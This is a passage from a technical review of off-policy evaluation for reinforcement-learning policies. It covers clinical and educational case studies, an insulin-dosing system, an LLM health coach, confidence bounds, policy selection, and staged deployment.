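The scale of the clinic score is arbitrary, so the errors are mainly useful for comparing methods. Spreading out the score improved the average error and ranking of all four estimators. A fitted model of the patient, used alone, was less successful than fitted models were on the simulated robots, with an error of 0.97 and a correlation of 0.59.

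The correlations overstate how well the estimators ranked the six policies, because one policy was usually much worse than the others. For one patient, five policies scored within about 4% of one another, while the sixth scored less than half as much. An estimator that placed only the worst policy correctly and ordered the other five at random would have an average correlation of 0.43. The ordinary estimators did only slightly better. When the score was spread out, they also detected some of the smaller differences.

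Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, also used a fitted model of the patient to evaluate six policies for each of four patients. They estimated a different total, the signal rewards plus the clinic measures. The model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling or state weighting did.

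These outcomes were less precise because the learned policies ran for a total of only 194 to 262 minutes per patient. If the six policies shared that time equally, each ran for about 32 to 44 minutes. The learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than constant stimulation, and most comparisons of symptoms and ratings showed no significant difference. With so little testing, that doesn't prove the two treatments work equally well.

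### Tutoring in a probability course

Gao, Gao and colleagues also tested their method on tutoring software for a university course in probability. For each of 12 problems, the software decides whether a student should work alone, get hints or see the full solution. The log covered 1,148 students over four years. In the fifth year, 140 students used one of four target policies.

The outcome was each student's *normalized learning gain*, calculated from exam scores before and after using the software:

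$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\sqrt{1-\text{score before}}}.$$

A student who improves from 36% to 60% has a gain of 0.24/0.8 = 0.3, the same as one who improves from 75% to 90%. The software also recorded a reward of 1 for each problem that a student answered at least 80% correctly without seeing the solution. Each year, this reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.03 to 0.18 with the learning gain, so success on the practice problems was only weakly related to how much a student learned.

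| Estimator | Error, gain at the end | Error, gain spread out | Spearman, gain at the end | Spearman, gain spread out | Regret, gain spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise importance sampling | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| State weighting | 2.33 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

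Regret here is a share of the best policy's learning gain. Importance sampling produced by far the best ranking, but if a team had chosen its top-ranked policy, students would still have lost about 41% of the possible gain. With four policies, swapping two neighbors in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8, so this large loss probably came from a small error, swapping the best two.

The true ranking is also uncertain. If the 140 students were split evenly, each policy had 35, and two policies' average gains would have to differ by about half the standard deviation of individual students' gains to be significantly different at the 95% level.

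In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried choosing a different policy for each type of student. The numbers of logged and test students match those in the 2023 study, so this appears to be a new analysis of the same trial. However, the 2023 paper describes a log collected under several policies, while the 2024 paper describes one collected under a single expert-designed policy that chose at random among three kinds of problem.

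If that policy gave each kind the same chance, only about one student in 531,000 (3¹²) would match a deterministic target policy on all 12 problems. One of the target policies overrode the random choice only for decisions that seemed critical, so it would have had much better coverage. Most standard estimators did not choose the best policy. Gao, Yang and colleagues also added simulated students and grouped students by their behavior on the first few problems, but the estimators still chose the wrong policy in 50 of 55 tests.

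The new method divided students into four groups based on their first interactions with the software, then chose the policy with the highest estimated value for each group. The software assigned policies at random during the trial, so the researchers could look up the results of students who had received the policy chosen for their group. In a group that rushed through the questions, the average gain was 24.0 with the method's choice and −11.7 with the best choice from the standard estimators. In a group that overused hints, the figures were 31.7 and −19.9.

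Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the groups were tiny. The trial included 12 students who rushed and 6 who overused hints, so each of the four policies was tried on about three students who rushed and one or two who overused hints. The results are a reason to run a larger trial, but they don't establish that students need different policies.

In an earlier example, from an educational game, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) deployed the policy with the highest importance-sampling estimate to players, according to Gao, Yang and colleagues, who don't report how the estimate compared with the result. A trial of the chosen policy can show whether it works, but the rejected policies must also be run to show whether the estimates ranked the candidates correctly.

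### Insulin doses in hospital

RL-DITR recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues built it from the records of 12,981 patients and described it in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023). One part of the system predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to a dose, and another chooses doses that should lead to good glucose levels while staying close to what doctors would give. On test records, its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.1 units.

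In the offline evaluation, which used self-normalized importance sampling, RL-DITR had a higher estimated value than the other methods. The reward for each glucose reading ranged from −1 to 1, and any reading below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) received −1. Wang and colleagues also found that glucose control was best in patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. These patients may have been easier to treat, a concern that also applies to the AI Clinician results.

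Sixteen patients then received doses from the system for up to five days. Their average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last. The share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

These results are encouraging about safety, but they don't test the offline estimate, for three reasons:

- **The outcome was different.** The trial's main measure was average glucose. A patient who stays at 8.6 mmol/L and one who swings between 3.5 and 13.7 have the same average, but the offline reward penalizes the second patient's low readings.
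- **The policy was different.** Doctors reviewed the doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of the recommendations. If they made each decision independently, only about 36% of patients would have received the system's doses at all ten reviews over five days.
- **The comparison was different.** The offline evaluation compared policies, while the trial compared the same patients before and after treatment. It had no control group, and ordinary insulin adjustments and standard hospital meals would probably have lowered their glucose too.

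The researchers could have tested the estimate more closely by calculating the offline reward from the trial data, since nurses or doctors measured each patient's glucose seven times a day. A randomized control group, which the single-arm trial lacked, would also have shown whether the system did better than doctors alone.

### A language-model health coach

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, October 2025) reports a pilot of a chatbot that gives health advice based on data from wearable devices. Seven students used it and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. Ozolcer and Bae then used the logs to compare four policies for deciding when the chatbot should use a tool, such as a web search or a program that analyzes the user's data.

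Of the four policies, always using a tool had the highest estimated overall value, at 0.30 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52), compared with 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.20) for never using one. The intervals overlap, and the result depends on how the overall value weights its parts. Always using a tool scored lowest of the four for successful tool use and engagement, and slightly lower than never using one for satisfaction.

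The estimates also suggest that constant tool use would harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But the pilot divided only seven people into four types, so a difference between types could easily be a difference between individuals.

Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn separately and state that they don't claim to estimate long-run value. They take the conversation before each reply as logged and estimate how a different choice would have affected that reply. A slow web search might earn a good rating now but make the user less patient later, and a per-turn estimate would miss the later effect. Average ratings did fall from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, although the reason isn't clear from the logs. Ozolcer and Bae did not run any of the four policies on new users, so even the per-turn estimates can't be compared with deployed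 outcomes.

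## When an estimate from logged data can justify deployment

A team with an off-policy estimate can discard the candidate policy, test it online, or deploy it without an online test. These decisions require different amounts of evidence because some mistakes are worse than others.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose an A/B test costs a web company 1 unit in staff time and lost clicks, and a real improvement is worth 20 units over its time in use. If the test always gives the right answer, it is worth running for any candidate policy with more than a 1-in-20 chance of being better than the current one. If the test misses half of real improvements, the threshold rises to 1 in 10. An estimate slightly below the current policy's value is therefore a poor reason to discard a candidate, unless the company has more candidates than it can test.

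A false positive then counts as 1 unit of loss and a false negative as 20, which is consistent with Egg's view that false negatives do more damage at Adyen.

If a bad policy would lose as much as a good one would gain, deploying without a test is worthwhile when the chance of an improvement is above 50%. The chance has to be above 95% if a bad policy would lose 19 times as much. The company may also be slow to notice a loss, because without a control group it can only compare clicks before and after the change, and ordinary weekly variation can easily hide a drop of 1%.

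When a bad policy can injure someone, false positives are usually the worse mistake, because nothing can undo the deaths they may cause. A false negative leaves patients on a treatment whose results doctors already know. It still does harm if the rejected policy would have saved lives, but a later trial can correct the rejection.

### Requiring a lower bound above the current value

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes a stricter rule for deployment, based on a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value instead of the estimate itself. A team using a 95% bound would deploy the new policy only if the bound exceeded the current policy's value.

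The simplest such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If every weighted reward $w_i r_i$ lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V \;\ge\; \hat V_{\text{IS}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 records, rewards between 0 and 1, and weights up to 10, the margin at 95% confidence is $10\sqrt{3.0/20{,}000}$, or about 0.12. This is too wide to be useful for click rates of a few percent. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1.5 million records.

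Hoeffding's inequality needs so many because it uses only the largest possible weighted reward. The *empirical Bernstein* bound also uses the variance observed in the log. In the 1,000-visit example, the new policy has an estimated value of 0.074, compared with 0.053 for the current one. The table shows how many visits would put the lower bound above 0.053, if the estimate and its variance stayed the same and the current policy's value were known exactly:

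| Method | Visits needed | Valid for any bounded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 217,000 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 14,300 | Yes |
| Normal approximation | 3,100 | No |

The normal approximation needs 70 times fewer visits than Hoeffding's inequality, but the conclusion would then rest on about 25 clicks on item B.

Sequences of decisions are much harder because the largest possible weight is a product over all the steps. Thomas and colleagues compared four bounds on 100,000 simulated episodes of driving a car up a hill, each 20 steps long. The largest possible weighted reward was more than a billion, but the largest in the log was about 316. The policy's value had to lie between 0 and 1, and the importance-sampling estimate was 0.191.

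| Bound | 95% lower bound on the value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

Anderson's bound depends on the largest weighted reward observed rather than the largest possible one, but it requires all episodes to come from one logging policy. The new bound allows several logging policies. It caps each weighted reward, here at about 100, and applies a version of the empirical Bernstein bound to the capped values. The analyst chooses the cap using 5% of the episodes and calculates the bound from the rest.

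Capping made the estimates at Criteo and Spotify misleading, but it does not invalidate a lower bound when rewards are non-negative. Capping can only lower the average of such rewards, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. Missing coverage also lowers plain importance-sampling estimates, so a team can use the bound without full coverage, although it may reject a good policy. The bound may not hold if the analyst self-normalizes the weights or leaves some rewards negative.

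Thomas and colleagues also tested the bound on a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. The policy chose between two classes of advertisements up to 20 times per user. The current policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With 2 million users in the log, the lower bound was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803, only 5% above the current policy's average. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data within weeks, but a hospital can't.

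### Approximate bounds and the assumptions behind them

Bounds that need less data require stronger assumptions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that guaranteed bounds need too much data for fields such as robotics, and that bootstrapped bounds need less data but are only approximate.

In a companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas and colleagues compared their guaranteed bound with bounds from a t-test and a bootstrap. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a skewed distribution, calculated a 95% lower bound on its mean, and repeated this 100,000 times for each sample size. The guaranteed bound never exceeded the true mean, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The bootstrap bound exceeded the true mean in about 5% of trials at every sample size, as intended. The t-test was too cautious in small samples, but its error rate approached 5% in larger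 ones.

This test was easier than many real ones because its distribution would almost never produce a value even 20 times the average, while the largest weighted reward in the car example was more than 1,600 times the average. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that both approximate methods can exceed the intended error rate for some distributions.

The direction of the likely error depends on the rewards and the estimator. If all rewards are non-negative and the log lacks the rare records with enormous weights, plain importance sampling underestimates the policy's value, so a lower bound is usually safe. With self-normalization, both the estimate and its bootstrapped lower bound can be too high if the missing records are of patients who would have died. The AI Clinician's bounds were bootstrapped from self-normalized estimates, so they lacked the protection that plain importance sampling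 gives.

To avoid selection bias, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the log to find one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the procedure returns no policy. If 20 unsuitable candidates were tested on the same log, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by mistake, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

Like ordinary confidence intervals, the guaranteed bounds do not account for incorrect propensities, confounding, or changes after the log ends. They also apply only to the recorded reward, so a policy that is almost certain to raise clicks can still drive customers away.

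### Choosing candidates for an online test

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that choosing the best of several policies is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating their values. This holds even though errors common to all the policies don't affect the choice.

If estimating a policy's value takes a very large log, selecting the better of two policies must take one too, because an analyst could use a selection method to estimate the value. The analyst asks the method to choose between the policy and an artificial alternative with a known value of 0.5. If the method picks the policy, the analyst raises the alternative's value to 0.75 and asks again. Ten choices narrow a value between 0 and 1 to within about 0.001. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of episodes required can grow as fast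 as $A^{H-1}$.

Some selection problems are still easy. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, even if their common value is hard to estimate. Selection is also easier when the log covers the candidates well. In simple simulated control tasks where it covered all of them, fitted Q evaluation chose policies close to the best after about 1,000 episodes.

It did much worse on logs from two Atari games. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies for each game and estimated their values on five datasets. The Kendall correlation between estimates and actual scores was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout, which means the estimates ordered only 56% of pairs of policies correctly for Seaquest and 51% for Breakout. Each figure pools the five datasets, which could make the ranking within a single dataset look worse than it was.

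A separate test on the two games avoids that problem by choosing one policy from each dataset. Random choices had average regrets of 0.40 to 0.70 of the gap between the best and worst candidates. Fitted Q evaluation did not consistently do better, and neither did a method that favors the policy whose Q-function is most consistent from one step to the next, or a combination of the two methods.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had much better results with a simulator of sepsis patients. They trained 96 policies with different settings and estimated each one's value from 10,000 simulated patients. They repeated the experiment ten times and compared the estimates with the true values:

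| Estimator | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Fitted model of the patient | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, self-normalized | 0.64 |

For all four estimators, the policy with the highest estimate was not always the best, but the top five usually included the best policy or one almost as good. An estimate can therefore be accurate enough to shortlist policies for testing but not to choose which one to deploy.

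Selecting a policy was easier in the simulator than it would be in a hospital. The log included everything that affected the patients, and the logging policy chose among eight treatments at random, so the log had excellent coverage and no confounding. In addition, a third of the candidate policies had been trained for only one or two rounds. Because rewards came only at the end of an episode, these policies were probably poor and easy to rank low.

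Fitted Q evaluation is slow because it requires a new series of regressions for every policy, whereas importance sampling can reuse one model of the propensities. Tang and Wiens therefore used importance sampling to cut the list from 96 policies to 24, then ranked those with fitted Q evaluation. The chosen policies were at least as good as those chosen by fitted Q evaluation alone, with roughly a quarter of the computation. With only 500 patients in the log, importance sampling was less reliable and sometimes removed good policies.

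Old A/B tests can also show whether a personalized policy is worth testing. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) simulates a treatment that raises the success rate from 10% to 80% in one group, leaves it at 50% in another, and lowers it from 80% to 10% in a third. If the groups were equally large, both options would have a 47% success rate overall, so an ordinary A/B test would find no difference. Giving each group its better option would raise the average to 70%, and the test's log already contains the data needed to discover this.

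Alves and colleagues study policies that keep learning after deployment, but the offline estimate treats these policies as fixed. They therefore use the estimates to screen candidates and don't expect the offline ranking to match the online ranking exactly.

### Scoring the whole shortlist

Regret@k accounts for only the best policy on a shortlist, even though users also experience the others during an online test. *SharpeRatio@k*, which Kiyohara and colleagues modeled on the Sharpe ratio, divides the best policy's gain over the logging policy by the standard deviation of the values of all $k$ policies.

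Take the news site's five invented policies, which would earn between 50 and 70 clicks per 1,000 visits, and suppose the current policy earns 62. Two estimators each choose three policies to test:

| Shortlist | Clicks per 1,000 visits | Regret@3 | SharpeRatio@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5, P4, P3 | 70, 65, 60 | 0 | 1.96 |
| P5, P2, P1 | 70, 55, 50 | 0 | 0.94 |

Both shortlists contain the best policy, so they have the same regret. The second also exposes users to two much worse policies, and its score is less than half the first's.

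Kiyohara and colleagues compared the score with older measures on seven simulated control tasks, with ten trials of each. The best estimator according to the score differed from the best according to rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, and from the best according to regret in 59. In one task, state weighting had the lowest regret and squared error, but its shortlists of more than three policies were among the worst.

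The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of harm, because it also penalizes differences among good policies. A shortlist with values of 64, 63.5 and 63 would score 4.9, compared with 1.96 for the shortlist containing P5. Yet the best policy on the higher-scoring shortlist gains only 2 clicks per 1,000 visits, while P5 gains 8. A company that can stop a bad test quickly should prefer the shortlist with P5. It makes sense to report the best and worst values on each shortlist as well as the ratio.

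### Checks before anyone runs the policy

Analysts can calculate the effective sample size from the probabilities that the logging and candidate policies assign to the logged actions, without looking at the rewards. They can therefore remove candidates with too little data to evaluate before seeing which ones look good. The effective sample size has to be large enough to detect a difference that would matter, so no single threshold suits every problem.

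The overall effective sample size can be large even when one group of patients has almost no relevant data. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records with an effective sample size of 2,000, but the policy recommends an unusual drug for 300 patients with kidney failure. If the effective sample size in that group is 1% of its records, the estimate for those patients is based on the equivalent of three patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends checking coverage separately in clinically important situations and reporting the share of decisions that lack reliable data. If one group lacks coverage, the hospital can keep its current treatment for those patients and evaluate the new policy only for the rest.

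The most direct way to check an estimator is to apply it to past policies whose A/B results are known. If its estimates for 20 such policies typically missed by 1 percentage point, a new estimated uplift of 0.5 points is weak evidence of an improvement. Some of that error comes from noise in the A/B tests, so the estimator may be more accurate than it appears. This check can expose faulty propensities and changes over time, which a confidence bound can't. It is less informative if the new policy differs much more from the logging policy than the old ones did.

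Analysts can calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reverse the conclusion. In the example of 1,000 patients with identical charts, half of whom received the drug, mortality was 18% among untreated patients and 27.5% overall, so never giving the drug looked better than what the doctors did.

Suppose the doctors' unrecorded impressions changed a patient's odds of treatment by up to a factor of $\Gamma$ in either direction. The 90 untreated patients who died may have been the kind the doctors usually treated, and would then deserve larger weights than the 410 who survived. In the worst case, the estimated mortality without the drug is

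$$\frac{90\,\Gamma}{90\,\Gamma + 410}.$$

This reaches 27.5% when $\Gamma$ is about 1.7, which corresponds to chances of treatment between 37% and 63% instead of 50% for everyone, so the apparent benefit is fragile. In the example, the doctors treated 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones, so the true $\Gamma$ is 4. That figure can't be calculated this way, so doctors have to judge how much they rely on information missing from the chart.

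**Distance from the logging policy.** *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* warns that if a learned policy differs substantially from what clinicians do, its evaluation deserves little confidence. One way to limit the difference is to mix the two policies, as Thomas and colleagues do when searching for candidate policies. At each decision, the mixed policy follows the new policy with probability $\alpha$ and the current one otherwise.

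Mixing helps most with long sequences. If the current policy splits its choices 50/50 and the new one 90/10, a mixture with $\alpha = 0.25$ splits them 60/40. Over 100 steps, the mean squared weight is about 50 for the mixture, compared with about 3 × 10²¹ for the new policy.

For single decisions, the benefit of the mixture is a smaller loss if the new policy turns out to be worse. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the mixture has a quarter of the new policy's uplift, so any loss is only a quarter as large. The error in the estimated uplift also falls to a quarter if both values come from the same log, so it is no easier to tell whether the new policy is better.

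### Increasing exposure in stages

After these checks, a team can give the policy a small share of decisions and increase it if the results are good. Suppose the news site has a million visits a week and a current click rate of 62 per 1,000. The table shows the smallest drop that would probably stand out from chance after one week, using a one-sided 95% margin:

| Share of visits given to the new policy | Smallest clear drop, in clicks per 1,000 visits |
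|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.8 |

The 1% stage would almost certainly expose a policy as bad as P1, which earns 12 fewer clicks per 1,000 visits than the current policy. The site would lose about 120 clicks during that stage, compared with 12,000 in a week of full deployment. A policy that earns one fewer click per 1,000 visits would probably go unnoticed until the 50% stage.

When a new policy makes a series of decisions, giving it to 1% of users produces complete episodes under that policy, but using it for a random 1% of decisions almost never does, so the team learns little about how the policy's decisions work together.

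Small stages can easily miss rare injuries. None of the 16 patients in the insulin trial had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. A trial would need about 300 patients with no such episode to rule out a rate above 1%.

Hospitals can start with *silent deployment*, in which the system makes recommendations from live data but the treating clinicians don't see them. This lets hospitals check whether the data arrive in time and how often the system recommends unusual doses, but not whether following the recommendations would help patients, because their treatment doesn't change.

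Zhao places silent deployment near the top of an *evidence ladder* with six rungs:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the recorded situations, actions and rewards match the medical decision? | Review by clinicians and others affected |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for coverage, confounding and missing data |
| Estimation | Is the policy's estimated value higher? | Several estimators, with confidence intervals |
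| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests by subgroup and with different rewards |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Silent deployment, then controlled use |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring and plans for withdrawal |

Each rung depends on the ones below it. The AI Clinician's high estimated value and narrow confidence interval belong to the estimation rung. The main objections to it concern identification, so a narrower interval would not resolve them.

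Zhao argues that a policy needs more evidence if its effects are immediate or hard to reverse. A phone reminder system can improve through cautious experiments on users, while a system that controls a drug or device may need earlier evidence and close supervision. Some harms also build up, so that one denied follow-up call may matter little, but repeated denials to the same group can leave it with worse care.

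The ladder comes from a narrative review, and Zhao doesn't test whether projects that follow it have better results. It still helps describe how far a project has progressed, and few have reached the prospective rung. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulated environment, and the other 45 had relied on historical records alone.

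### Using the estimates inside an A/B test

Simulations by Konishi and colleagues showed that off-policy weights can also make an online test more precise. If the two policies were identical, a weighted comparison would give a difference of exactly zero, while the groups' average rewards would still differ by chance.

*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* measured the benefit in simulations with ten possible actions and one decision per user. It describes the difference between the policies by the average variance of their importance weights. The table shows how many times smaller the variance of the estimated uplift was than in an ordinary comparison:

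| Variance of the weights | Groups of equal size | One group four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 19 | 27 |
| About 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| About 100 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Cutting the variance by a factor of 19 improves precision as much as having 19 times as many users. The benefit was larger when the groups were unequal, because the precision of an ordinary comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. With weighting, records from the larger group also help estimate how well the smaller group's policy performs. This makes the method especially useful early in a staged rollout, when few users have the new policy.

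Because errors in estimated propensities compound over long horizons, the paper also tests a version that relies less on weights that are likely to be wrong and moves toward the ordinary comparison as the expected errors grow. In simulated recommendations with estimated propensities, this version was more accurate than the ordinary comparison at every horizon from 1 to 32 steps, but its advantage was smaller at longer horizons. If the two policies never choose the same action and the propensities reflect this, the weighted estimate is identical to the ordinary one.
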